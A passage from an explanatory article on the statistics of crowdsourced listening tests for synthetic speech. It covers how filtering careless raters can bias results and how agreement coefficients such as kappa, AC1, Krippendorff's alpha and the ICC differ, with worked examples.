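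The American raters seem to have been less careful than the others, though. The attention check has a right answer, and they missed it far more often than the Canadians did. Maniati and colleagues don't explain the difference. The American test drew 785 raters and finished in four hours, while the British and Canadian tests drew far fewer and took two to three weeks, so the American job may have attracted more people working fast.

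Filtering also changed the mix of raters, because raters from different countries failed at such different rates. Each clip had at least ten American ratings, five British and two Canadian. Applying each country's pass rate to those minimums gives roughly the following.

| Country | Raters | Ratings per clip before | Ratings per clip after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 785 | 10 | 4.9 | 59% | 49% |
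| Britain | 151 | 5 | 3.3 | 29% | 33% |
| Canada | 51 | 2 | 1.9 | 12% | 19% |

The 51 Canadians made up about one in twenty raters but supplied almost a fifth of the retained ratings. If a few of them had unusual rating habits, those habits would affect the scores more after filtering than before.

### What filtering gains

Suppose 100 raters compare two synthetic voices. Eighty are attentive and score the voices 4.4 and 4.0 on average. The other 20 click at random, so they give both voices about 3.0 on average. Across all 100 raters, the averages are 4.12 and 3.80, which shrinks the gap from 0.40 to 0.32. A filter then removes 16 of the random clickers and, by mistake, 4 attentive raters. The remaining 76 attentive raters and 4 clickers give averages of 4.33 and 3.95, a gap of 0.38.

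A stricter filter would bring the gap even closer to 0.40, but it would leave fewer raters and make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how much the result would vary if the experimenter repeated the test with new raters. Dividing the gap by its standard error shows how clearly it stands out from chance. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of one point for the difference between one rater's two scores.

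| Filter | Attentive raters left | Clickers left | Measured gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Moderate | 76 | 4 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 0.39 | 2.8 |

The strict filter gives the most accurate gap but the weakest evidence that the gap is real. Under these assumptions, a filter that catches 16 of the 20 clickers leaves weaker evidence than no filter if it also removes more than 12 attentive raters. Filtering helps more if random clicking produces more spread-out differences than honest rating does, which is likely. If the clickers' differences are twice as spread out, the last column becomes 2.5, 3.2 and 2.7, and the moderate filter still gives the strongest evidence.

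The most useful evidence from real raters comes from Naderi and Cutler, who ran the same test on five separate days, with different raters each day and an average of 89 people per run. The raters scored four noise-removal systems and the original noisy speech. Naderi and Cutler then split the submissions into those that passed a given criterion and those that failed it, and calculated system scores from each group. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), for which 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how well each group's scores agreed across the five runs.

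They calculated it twice, once with raw scores and once with difference scores. The raw scores are the ordinary averages for each system. The difference scores subtract the score of the noisy speech in the same run, so they measure how much each system improved the sound.

| Criterion | Raw scores, passed | Raw scores, failed | Difference scores, passed | Difference scores, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
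| Control clip | 0.705 | 0.063 | 0.899 | 0.281 |
| Room test | 0.685 | 0.451 | 0.901 | 0.455 |
| Headset detected | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.825 | 0.818 |
| All criteria together | 0.719 | 0.286 | 0.907 | 0.556 |

Raw scores from submissions that failed the control clip barely agreed in value from one day to the next, but they ranked the systems in a broadly similar order. Their average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.74, compared with 0.94 for submissions that passed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Headset detection made no significant difference, which is consistent with it missing many ordinary headphones.

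Naderi and Cutler warn that these groups were unequal in size, so the figures can't give the exact effect of each criterion. About one submission in nine failed, so the failed group's scores rested on roughly an eighth as many ratings as the passing group's and would have been less stable for that reason alone. The headset rows may show some of this effect, since the two groups there were closer in size and both agreed less well across runs than the approved submissions as a whole. A fairer test would compare the failed group with a random set of passing submissions of the same size.

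Comparing passing submissions with failed ones also overstates the benefit of filtering, because the practical choice is between using only the passing submissions and using all of them. When only 11% fail, those two sets of scores can't differ much.

The difference scores agreed much better than the raw ones (0.907 against 0.719) because one day's raters may be slightly more generous with every clip than another day's, and subtracting the score they gave the noisy speech removes most of that generosity. The best of the four systems improved on the noisy speech by 0.42 to 0.52 points in every run, and the weakest by 0.11 to 0.17. Each of the two middle systems beat the other in two runs, and they tied in one. They were probably about equally good, so no filter would have settled their order.

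Unlike the five-run study, *SOMOS* allows a comparison between all the ratings and the filtered ones. For each version of the data, Maniati and colleagues dropped a random half of the raters, recalculated the averages, and compared them with the averages from all the raters, repeating this 1,000 times.

| | All ratings | Filtered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, single clips | 0.787 | 0.822 |
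| Mean squared error, single clips | 0.091 | 0.157 |
| Correlation, systems | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Mean squared error, systems | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Filtering slightly improved the correlation for single clips, but the squared error grew by about 70%, from 0.091 to 0.157. Nearly all of that growth comes from having fewer ratings. The squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so keeping only 59.8% of them would raise it from 0.091 to 0.152. The correlation still rose, presumably because removing the uninformative ratings moves the scores of good and bad clips further apart, as in the example with the 20 clickers.

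Filtering hardly mattered for whole systems, because each had about 1,800 ratings before filtering and over 1,000 afterwards, enough for a steady average either way. The researchers also had one experienced American linguist rate about 100 submissions' worth of clips. The linguist's system scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the American crowd's, 0.88 with the British crowd's and 0.90 with those of all three countries combined. These figures appear to come from unfiltered ratings. If so, the American crowd ranked the 200 systems almost as well as the British crowd, even though half of its submissions looked suspicious, compared with a third of the British ones.

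Filtering matters more when training a program to predict listeners' scores for single clips. The best of three such programs reached a Spearman correlation of 0.313 with the full ratings and 0.444 with the filtered ones. Each version was tested on the same kind of ratings it was trained on, so part of the gain may come from filtered ratings being easier to predict rather than from a better program.

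### Scores move more than rankings

A filter can change the numbers a great deal even if it leaves the order of the systems unchanged. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) studied the standard rule for rejecting raters in MUSHRA, a test in which raters score several versions of a recording from 0 to 100. The rule rejects anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items. The researchers collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 native speakers and tried different cut-offs on the Hindi ratings.

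As the cut-off rose, the synthetic voices scored lower and the human recording scored higher. The ranking of the three synthetic systems stayed the same at every cut-off. With only three systems, there were few chances for the ranking to change, although the top two were less than one point apart (67.65 and 66.74).

The shift makes it risky to compare scores across studies. A voice may score 68 in one study and 65 in another only because the second used a stricter rejection rule. The standard cut-off also looks very harsh for this kind of material. In the Hindi test, the hidden recording scored 84 on average, which is below the cut-off, even though the raters had been recruited through agencies and had gone through several training sessions.

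Random clickers pull every voice's average on a five-point scale towards the middle, so removing their ratings raises the scores of good voices and lowers those of bad ones. Two companies that test the same voice with the same kind of crowd will publish different averages if one filters out these raters and the other doesn't.

### Raters who fail for other reasons

Many people fail checks for reasons other than careless clicking or bad luck. Someone may fail a spoken check because of weak English, an old phone or hearing loss, and if such people share opinions about voices, filtering removes those opinions too.

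Survey researchers have found the same problem with written checks. In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found that passing attention questions was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so a study that excludes everyone who fails represents a narrower part of the public than it seems to.

This matters if the groups disagree about the systems. Suppose the American raters in a test like *SOMOS* give an average of 3.6, the British 3.4 and the Canadians 3.2. The change in the mix of countries would lower the overall average from 3.49 to 3.46, a change hardly anyone would notice. Now suppose the test compares two voices with different accents. Americans prefer voice A by half a point, and British and Canadian raters prefer voice B by half a point. Voice A leads by 0.09 points before filtering, and voice B leads by 0.01 after it, even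 though no rater's preference has changed.

The experimenter can correct this by averaging each country's ratings separately and combining the three averages in the original proportions of 10 to 5 to 2. Each remaining American rating then counts for more, so the result is a little noisier. The correction works only for characteristics the experimenter has recorded, such as country in Maniati and colleagues' study. Few experimenters know which raters had a faulty earphone, so they can't correct for that in the same way.

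### Checks that come after random assignment

In most listening tests, each rater hears clips from many systems, so discarding a rater removes ratings from all of them and the comparison stays reasonably fair. Filtering is much riskier when each rater hears only one system. If raters have to hold a ten-minute conversation with a voice assistant, for example, the experimenter will probably assign each person to one assistant at random and compare the groups.

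Random assignment makes the groups alike to begin with, so a difference in scores must come from the assistants or from chance. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that discarding people afterwards can undo this. If the assigned treatment affects who fails the check, the people left in each group are no longer alike. Aronow and his colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in the social sciences that had dropped people who failed such a check.

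The problem can occur even when failure rates are equal. For example, 300 raters, 100 of each of three types, might rate two voices of equal quality. Voice A speaks fast and voice B is muffled.

- Raters with weak English fail the check when they hear the fast voice and pass with the muffled one. They are generous and would give either voice a 5.
- Raters with poor loudspeakers pass with the fast voice and fail with the muffled one. They would give either voice a 3.
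- The rest pass with both and would also give either voice a 3.

Each voice loses exactly a third of its raters. Voice A is left with the second and third types, whose ratings average 3.0, and voice B with the first and third types, whose ratings average 4.0. Voice B therefore looks one point better, although the two voices are equal. Aronow and colleagues use the same construction, without the voices, in their proof.

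Something similar happened when they repeated an earlier survey experiment about nuclear weapons with more than 2,700 people on Mechanical Turk, this time keeping everyone who failed the check. The failure rates in two of the conditions were close, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first and 63.7% in the second.

Aronow and colleagues also work out how wrong a filtered result could be. The experimenter is interested in the raters who would have passed whichever voice they heard. Suppose 100 raters hear each voice and 10 fail in each group. Of the 90 who passed with voice B, up to 10 might have failed with voice A, and nobody knows which ones. Removing the 10 highest of the 90 scores gives a lower limit on the average voice B score among the raters of interest, and removing the 10 lowest gives an upper limit.

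For example, suppose voice B's 90 scores are 20 fives, 40 fours, 20 threes and 10 twos, which average 3.78. The average falls to 3.63 without the 10 highest scores and rises to 4.00 without the 10 lowest. If voice A has the same scores, the true difference between the voices could be anywhere from −0.38 to +0.38. These are worst cases, and real bias will normally be much smaller. But a 10% failure rate is ordinary, and the resulting range is about as wide as many of the differences that listening tests try to find.

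The check may also measure opinion instead of attention. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2023) describes an experiment in which people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it had described. Their answers partly reflected their existing beliefs about the economy. Dropping the people who answered wrongly made the results support a hypothesis that was probably false.

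Dropping listeners who don't believe what they were told about a voice can inflate its scores. Suppose a study tests whether people rate a synthetic voice higher when told that it is a human recording. At the end, the researcher asks what kind of voice it was and drops everyone who was told "human" but answers "synthetic". Some of them will have missed the message, but others will have read it and not believed it because the voice sounded artificial to them. Most of the remaining listeners in that group found the voice convincing, so their scores will be high whether or not the message had any effect.

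The safest solution is to check raters before randomly assigning them to an assistant. Aronow and colleagues show that discarding people who fail a check at this stage doesn't bias the comparison, although the results then describe only the kind of people who pass. A hearing test, a headphone test and a practice attention check can all be done this early. After assignment, the experimenter should keep everyone in the main analysis. Careless raters will shrink the difference between assistants, as they did in the example with 20 clickers, but they are unlikely to create one.

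### Rules that assume the answer

The fourth rule in *SOMOS* flagged 36.4% of submissions because their ratings for the synthetic clips were about as high as for the real recording. The rule is only reasonable if the real recording is clearly better. If some of the synthetic voices were nearly as good, it would discard ratings from listeners who judged them correctly.

Suppose a set of synthetic voices is as natural as the human speaker, and 100 honest raters each give the synthetic clips an average of 4.0. The single human recording also averages 4.0, with 25 raters giving it a 5, 50 a 4 and 25 a 3. The rule, which assumes that human speech sounds more natural, discards everyone who gave the recording a 3 or a 4. The remaining 25 raters all gave it a 5, so filtering creates a one-point lead for the human speaker.

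The rule isn't even very good at catching people who don't listen. A random clicker gives the human recording any score from 1 to 5 with equal probability, while the average of 20 random scores stays close to 3. The rule therefore flags the clicker nearly always after a 1 or a 2, usually after a 3, and almost never after a 4 or a 5, which comes to a little over half the time. In the example above, the same rule flags 75% of honest raters who hear no difference.

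The American figures in *SOMOS* suggest that its rules may have discarded some careful work. In the American sample, 12.1% of submissions failed the spoken check. If all of these came from people clicking at random, and one random clicker in five passed by luck, about 15% of submissions were random. The four rules together discarded 51%, which leaves 36% that random clicking doesn't explain. Some of that 36% probably came from people who followed the spoken instruction and took little care over the rest, but it would be surprising if all of it did.

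In fairness to Maniati and colleagues, their systems dated from 2022 or earlier, and the real speaker may well have been clearly better than nearly all of them. None of the linguist's submissions triggered any of the four rules. The linguist is only one listener, but this is the right kind of evidence because the linguist's attention was not in doubt.

The assumption is much harder to defend for newer voices. In the customer-service experiments on Prolific, listeners preferred talking to the synthetic voice rather than a human actor in more than a third of trials. Varadhan and colleagues had 15 Tamil listeners compare each synthetic system with a human recording on a scale from −3 to +3, without telling them which was which. One system, StyleTTS2, scored 0.24 points higher than the human.

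StyleTTS2 scored only 71 in the researchers' standard MUSHRA test, against 85 for the human recording. The researchers think the test format caused much of this gap. Raters can play a copy of the recording labelled as the reference, and they tend to mark a voice down for differing from it, even if the difference is just another natural way of saying the sentence. When the researchers removed the labelled copy but kept the hidden one, StyleTTS2 rose to 77 and the human recording fell to 79. A rule that rejects people for giving the hidden recording less than 90 favours raters who are good at matching clips to the labelled copy, and it may remove those who judge each voice on its merits.

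The check that Lechler and colleagues used in their MUSHRA tests is safer, because no reasonable opinion about synthetic voices could lead someone to score a badly damaged copy above the original. The second rule in *SOMOS* is easier to defend than the fourth. A person who scores a clear human recording as 1 or 2 for naturalness probably misunderstood the task, but someone who gives it a 4 and the best synthetic voices a 5 may be right.

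Filtering by submission has a smaller problem of the same type. Each *SOMOS* submission contained 20 synthetic clips, so rating one clip 5 instead of 3 raised the average by 0.1, which could push the submission over the threshold for being discarded. An excellent system would then lose some of its highest ratings partly because they were so high. The effect on any one system is probably tiny, but it works against the best systems.

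### Setting the rules first and reporting both results

Four yes-or-no rules can be combined in 16 ways, even before anyone adjusts a threshold. An experimenter who sees the scores first can try several combinations and settle on the one that favours the new system, perhaps without realising it. The remedy is to write down the rules, including what happens to a rater who fails only once, before collecting any ratings. Checking by hand for suspicious patterns, which Maniati and colleagues did with their main data, is better done in a small pilot.

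The experimenter should publish the results both with and without filtering, which will often show that filtering made little difference. Kim reports only the judgements of people who passed the attention check. In one comparison, the first version of the new assistant won 45.6% of judgements, tied 23.0% and lost 31.3%, with a p-value of 0.01. Those percentages correspond to 115 wins, 58 ties and 79 losses, so 48 of the 300 judgements are missing.

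If the missing judgements came from people clicking at random, they would add about 16 to each total. The new assistant would have 131 wins and 95 losses, and a simple test that ignores ties gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the result holds up. It would reverse only if nearly all of the missing judgements favoured the older assistant, which is very unlikely for people who did not prefer a real instructor's advice to silence.

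Berinsky, Margolis and Sances suggest reporting results separately for each level of attention. In a test with three checks, that would mean separate scores from raters who passed all three, two, one and none. Aronow and colleagues like the openness of this approach, but point out that it brings back the bias from discarding raters if the checks come after random assignment.

A research group can also let other people choose which ratings to discard. The public release of *SOMOS* contains 374,955 ratings, along with statistics on how reliable each rater's submissions looked. Someone who distrusts the fourth rule can apply the other three and recalculate every score, with almost no extra work for Maniati and colleagues.

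When the filtered and unfiltered results disagree, the discarded ratings are worth studying separately. Random clickers give every voice about 3.0 on average, so they show no preference. In the example with 100 raters, the 20 people the moderate filter removed would show a gap of about 0.08, and only because 4 of them were attentive. If the discarded raters instead prefer the other voice by 0.3 points, and there are enough of them to rule out chance, they were listening. The experimenter then needs to find out who they are and what they heard before excluding them.

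## Computing agreement between raters

Once the filtering is done, the experimenter can work out how far the remaining raters agree with one another. Statisticians have devised many coefficients for this, and two of them can give very different figures for the same ratings. Most of them have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance and in whether they treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

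### Percentage agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of clips on which two raters give the same answer. If they judge 100 clips and agree on 90, their agreement is 0.90. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the clips. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999), a review of agreement measures, reports that early studies of agreement used only this figure.

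Raters can agree often without paying any attention. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, two observers each call 80% of cases "appropriate". If they chose at random at that rate, they would still agree on 68% of cases, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Chance agreement rises as the answers become more lopsided. Most replies from a good voice assistant are acceptable, and two raters who click "yes" 95% of the time without listening will agree on about 90% of them.

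### Cohen's kappa and rare answers

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Kappa takes each rater's own rate of using each answer and works out how often the two would match by accident:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = Σ p_Ak × p_Bk

Here p_a is the observed agreement, and p_Ak and p_Bk are the shares of clips that raters A and B put in category k. Suppose two raters judge 100 replies as acceptable or not.

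| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| A: not acceptable | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two raters judge 100 replies and agree on 90, so observed agreement, p_a, is 0.90. Each rater says "yes" to 90 replies and "no" to 10, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 "yes" replies and 45 "no" replies and split on the same 10, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. The raters disagree equally often in both cases, but kappa is lower in the first because "no" is rare, which raises the agreement expected by chance. That leaves only 18 points between chance and perfect agreement, and the 10 disagreements account for more than half of them.

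Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards this as a fault in kappa. Kappa's chance term treats every answer as if it could have been a guess, whereas in practice raters guess only when they are unsure. Gwet estimates how often at least one rater is guessing from how evenly the answers divide, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. A guess agrees with the other rater's answer half the time, so chance agreement is half of that:

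AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = 2π(1 − π)

For the 100 replies, π is 0.9 and p_e is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. With q categories instead of two, p_e is Σ π_k(1 − π_k) divided by q − 1.

The choice between 0.44 and 0.88 depends on what the raters were doing, which the table of 100 replies can't show. The next table follows Gwet's model, in which two raters make mistakes independently. In the first three rows, each rater correctly judges 95% of good replies and 95% of bad replies. In the last row, each rater clicks "yes" at random 95% of the time without listening.

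| Raters | Bad replies in the set | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Careful | 10% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Careful | 2% | 0.905 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Not listening | any | 0.905 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The first three rows support Gwet. The raters are equally careful in all three, and kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.25 only because bad replies become rarer. The last row is a serious problem for AC1 in crowdsourcing, because AC1 is highest for two raters who never listened to the replies. Gwet's formula assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to pick either label, but a lazy rater who has noticed that most replies are fine has no reason to guess that way.

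Kappa's low value in the third row is also partly justified. When only 2% of replies are bad, a rater who is right 95% of the time wrongly rejects many more good replies than there are bad ones, and only 28% of the "no" verdicts are correct. AC1 is reasonable for a company that only wants the overall pass rate and has other evidence that its raters were listening, but kappa is more informative if the company uses raters to find the bad replies. Xie (2013) argues for AC1 over kappa, also using two raters and yes-or-no judgements, but this does not settle the question for unsupervised raters.

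An experimenter can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the four counts along with both coefficients. Readers can then see that when one rater in the example rejected a reply, the other rejected it only half the time. Another option is to test the raters on a set with about as many bad replies as good ones, where kappa and AC1 are nearly equal.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters to judge every clip, which rarely happens online. Fleiss (1971), in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, generalised kappa to any fixed number of raters per clip, and different clips can have different raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over clips. Chance agreement is Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of all ratings in category k. The formula pools everyone's ratings instead of using each rater's own category rates because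 raters differ from clip to clip.

The rest of this section uses the following twelve ratings, three for each of four clips on a five-point scale.

| Clip | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

Each clip has three pairs of raters. One pair agrees on each of the first three clips and all three agree on the fourth, so 6 of the 12 pairs agree, or 0.50. The ratings include one 1, two 2s, two 3s, five 4s and two 5s, so chance agreement is (1 + 4 + 4 + 25 + 4) / 144 = 0.26. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.50 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.32.

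Fleiss' kappa can be low even when raters never differ by more than one point, because it counts only exact matches and treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. It suits categories and pass-or-fail verdicts but not opinion scales. For two fixed raters, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected the published standard errors for both the weighted and unweighted versions of Cohen's kappa, which had mostly been too large.

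Fleiss' kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. Gwet gives a table of 125 cases in which two raters both said "positive" 118 times and disagreed on the other seven. They agreed on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet concludes that the negative value contradicts common sense, although the raters never agreed on a negative case.

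### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, who studied methods of analysing texts and media, developed a coefficient that starts from disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement, D_o, is the average distance between two ratings of the same clip. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the average distance between any two ratings in the data, regardless of clip. If ratings of the same clip differ as much on average as ratings of different clips, alpha is 0.

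The experimenter chooses the distance to suit the scale. For nominal data, which are categories with no order, the distance is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For interval data, where the steps on the scale are equal, it is the squared difference, so the distance between 3 and 5 is four times the distance between 4 and 5.

The squared differences between ratings of the same clip add up to 6 over 12 pairs across the four clips, so D_o is 6 / 12 = 0.50. The twelve ratings form 66 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 203, so D_e is 203 / 66 = 3.08. Interval alpha is 1 − 0.50 / 3.08 = 0.84.

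The ordinal distance is for scales whose steps have an order but may not be equal. It depends on how many ratings lie between two points of the scale, counting half of the ratings at each end:

d(c, k) = (n_c / 2 + all ratings strictly between c and k + n_k / 2)²

Here n_c and n_k are the numbers of ratings at the two points. In the example there are five 4s and two 5s, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 3.5², or 12.25. The distance between 1 and 2 is 1.5², or 2.25. A one-point disagreement therefore counts for more where ratings are concentrated, which for current synthetic voices is the top of the scale.

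Krippendorff also works through a data set with four observers and 12 items. These are his figures next to those for the four clips.

| Distance | Four clips | Krippendorff's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.38 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | 0.81 | 0.815 |
| Interval | 0.84 | 0.849 |

Nominal alpha for the clips is so much lower because every disagreement is between close ratings, and nominal alpha counts these as full disagreements. It differs slightly from the Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 because alpha corrects for small samples. With hundreds of ratings the two are practically identical, and nominal alpha shares kappa's weakness with rare answers. For the 100 replies, nominal alpha is 0.45.

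For five-point opinion ratings, both the ordinal and interval distances are defensible. Ordinal makes sense because "good" and "excellent" may not be the same distance apart as "poor" and "fair". But averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS) already treats the steps as equal, so interval alpha is the natural choice to report with a MOS. Readers cannot interpret an alpha unless they know which distance the study used.

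Alpha can also handle clips with different numbers of ratings, which filtering usually produces. It weights each clip's average distance by the clip's number of ratings and excludes clips with only one rating, since there is nothing to compare. In Krippendorff's example, 7 of the 48 possible ratings were missing and another was the only rating for its item, so the calculation used 40.

Suppose filtering removes the last rating of clip 3 and two of the three ratings of clip 4. Clip 4 drops out because it has only one rating left, and eight ratings remain on the other three clips. The average squared differences within those clips are 0.67, 0.67 and 1. Weighting them by the number of ratings per clip (3, 3 and 2) gives a D_o of 0.75. D_e for the eight ratings is 3.96, so alpha is 0.81. The experimenter doesn't have to cut clips 1 and 2 to two ratings each or fill in the missing ratings.

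### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips. In its simplest form, each rating is the sum of an overall average, the clip's own quality and noise:

ICC = variance between clips / (variance between clips + variance of the noise)

To estimate it, the experimenter needs two quantities from an analysis of variance. The within-clip mean square (WMS) is the average variance among ratings of the same clip. For the four clips, these variances are 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, so WMS is 0.25. The between-clip mean square (BMS) is the variance of the clip means multiplied by the number of ratings per clip, k. Here it is 1.66 × 3 = 4.97. The ICC for a single rater is:

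ICC(1,1) = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × WMS) = 4.72 / 5.47 = 0.86

For the mean of all k raters it is:

ICC(1,k) = (BMS − WMS) / BMS = 4.72 / 4.97 = 0.95

The figure for the mean is higher because averaging cancels some of the noise. Both figures are correct. The single-rater figure measures how reliable one person's score for a clip is, while the figure for the mean measures how reliable the clip's MOS is.

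Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms of the ICC and found that many researchers did not know that the forms differed, or did not report which one they had used. The first number in ICC(1,1) gives the study design. In design 1, each clip has its own set of raters. In designs 2 and 3, the same raters judge every clip. The experimenter regards them as a sample from a larger pool in design 2 and as the only raters of interest in design 3.

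Design 1 requires a one-way analysis, which can't separate a rater's harshness from random error. The other two designs allow a two-way analysis, which separates differences in the raters' average harshness (the mean square JMS) from the residual variation (EMS). Design 2 measures absolute agreement, which counts those differences as error, and Design 3 measures consistency, which does not.

For example, suppose one rater gives three clips 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. The second rater's scores are always one point lower. This constant difference doesn't affect consistency, ICC(3,1), which is 1, but it lowers absolute agreement, ICC(2,1), to 0.67. If different people had rated each clip, the same scores would give an ICC(1,1) of 0.60.

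Shrout and Fleiss applied all six forms to one table of four judges' ratings of six targets. In these formulas, n is the number of targets.

| Design | One rater | Result | Mean of four raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: different raters per target | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)WMS) | 0.17 | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 0.44 |
| 2: same raters, absolute agreement | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.29 | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.62 |
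| 3: same raters, consistency | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS) | 0.71 | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 0.91 |

The results range from 0.17 to 0.91 because the judges differed greatly in how high they scored overall (JMS was 32.49 and EMS only 1.02). A researcher could truthfully report 0.91 to make these ratings look good, or make them look almost worthless by using the one-way formula by mistake. ICC(3,k) is equivalent to Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, so reporting only "alpha = 0.91" is ambiguous.

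### Why crowdsourced ratings are different

On a crowdsourcing platform, each clip is rated by whoever takes its batch. One clip may get a harsh rater and a generous one, while the next gets two other people. A clip's MOS therefore depends on which raters it got, so differences in harshness should count as noise. This is design 1, which is why a one-way ICC or Krippendorff's alpha suits most crowdsourced scores. Two-way forms suit a laboratory panel in which every rater hears every clip.

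Shrout and Fleiss's first design doesn't fit crowdsourced ratings perfectly. It treats the noise in each rating as independent of the noise in all others, but a crowdsourced rater scores ten clips or more and may be harsh or generous on all of them. This shifts the scores of a whole batch together, which can make clips from different batches look more different than they are. Giving each rater a new random mix of clips mostly solves this, but the problem remains if every rater of a clip gets the same ten clips.

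One-way ICCs can also understate reliability when only the comparison between systems matters. If every rater hears one clip from each of five systems, a harsh rater lowers all five scores equally, so the differences between systems stay the same. A crossed random-effects model fits this case better. It estimates separate variances for clips, raters and the remaining noise, even if each rater heard only some of the clips or the numbers of ratings are unequal. *ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025) used such a model, along with Krippendorff's alpha, for a test of synthetic Persian speech.

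When every clip has the same number of ratings, the one-way ICC for a single rater and interval alpha are almost the same statistic. Both compare the variance within clips with the variance overall. They differ noticeably for the four clips (0.86 and 0.84) only because there are so few. With thousands of clips they match to the third decimal place, so a large study can report either. Alpha is easier to use after filtering, when the clips no longer have equal numbers of ratings.

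### From one rater to the mean of several

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability of one rater. If a single rating has a total variance of 1 and the single-rater ICC is ρ, the real differences between clips have variance ρ and the noise has variance 1 − ρ.

Averaging k ratings of a clip leaves its real quality unchanged, so the variance between clips is still ρ. The noise partly cancels out, and its variance falls to (1 − ρ) / k. The reliability of the mean is therefore:

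ρ_k = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the usual version:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the four clips, 3 × 0.863 / (1 + 2 × 0.863) = 0.95, the same as the direct calculation.

The *Cottage* study of environmental sounds provides a check using real data. Lin and colleagues collected five quality ratings per clip for sounds from two existing collections, RELATE and XACLE, which already had ratings of relevance, or how well each sound matched its text description.

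| Ratings | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELATE, quality | 0.317 | 0.699 | 0.317 |
| XACLE, quality | 0.322 | 0.704 | 0.322 |
| RELATE, relevance | 0.449 | 0.762 | 0.446 |
| XACLE, relevance | 0.435 | 0.755 | 0.435 |

For the first row, 5 × 0.317 / (1 + 4 × 0.317) = 1.585 / 2.268 = 0.699, as reported. The second row also matches, but the last two don't, since five raters would give about 0.80 and 0.79. Solving the formula for k gives about 4 for both, so the older relevance ratings probably had four raters per clip on average. The means in the table therefore understate how much more raters agreed about relevance than about quality. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to raters having a written description to check relevance against, while quality is more a matter of taste.

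Reporting only one of the two figures can mislead readers. The alpha of 0.317 for the *Cottage* ratings might make them seem useless, while the 0.699 alone might lead readers to overestimate how well any one worker heard the clips. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the mean of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, but the researcher drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman–Brown formula). Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures when the conclusions concern individuals but the analysis uses means.

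The Persian speech test shows the same gap for synthetic voices. It counted ratings from 22 unpaid volunteers, and the 90 samples had a median of seven raters each.

| Question | Ordinal alpha | Reliability of the mean, from the model | Spearman–Brown applied to alpha, seven raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.418 | 0.819 | 0.83 |
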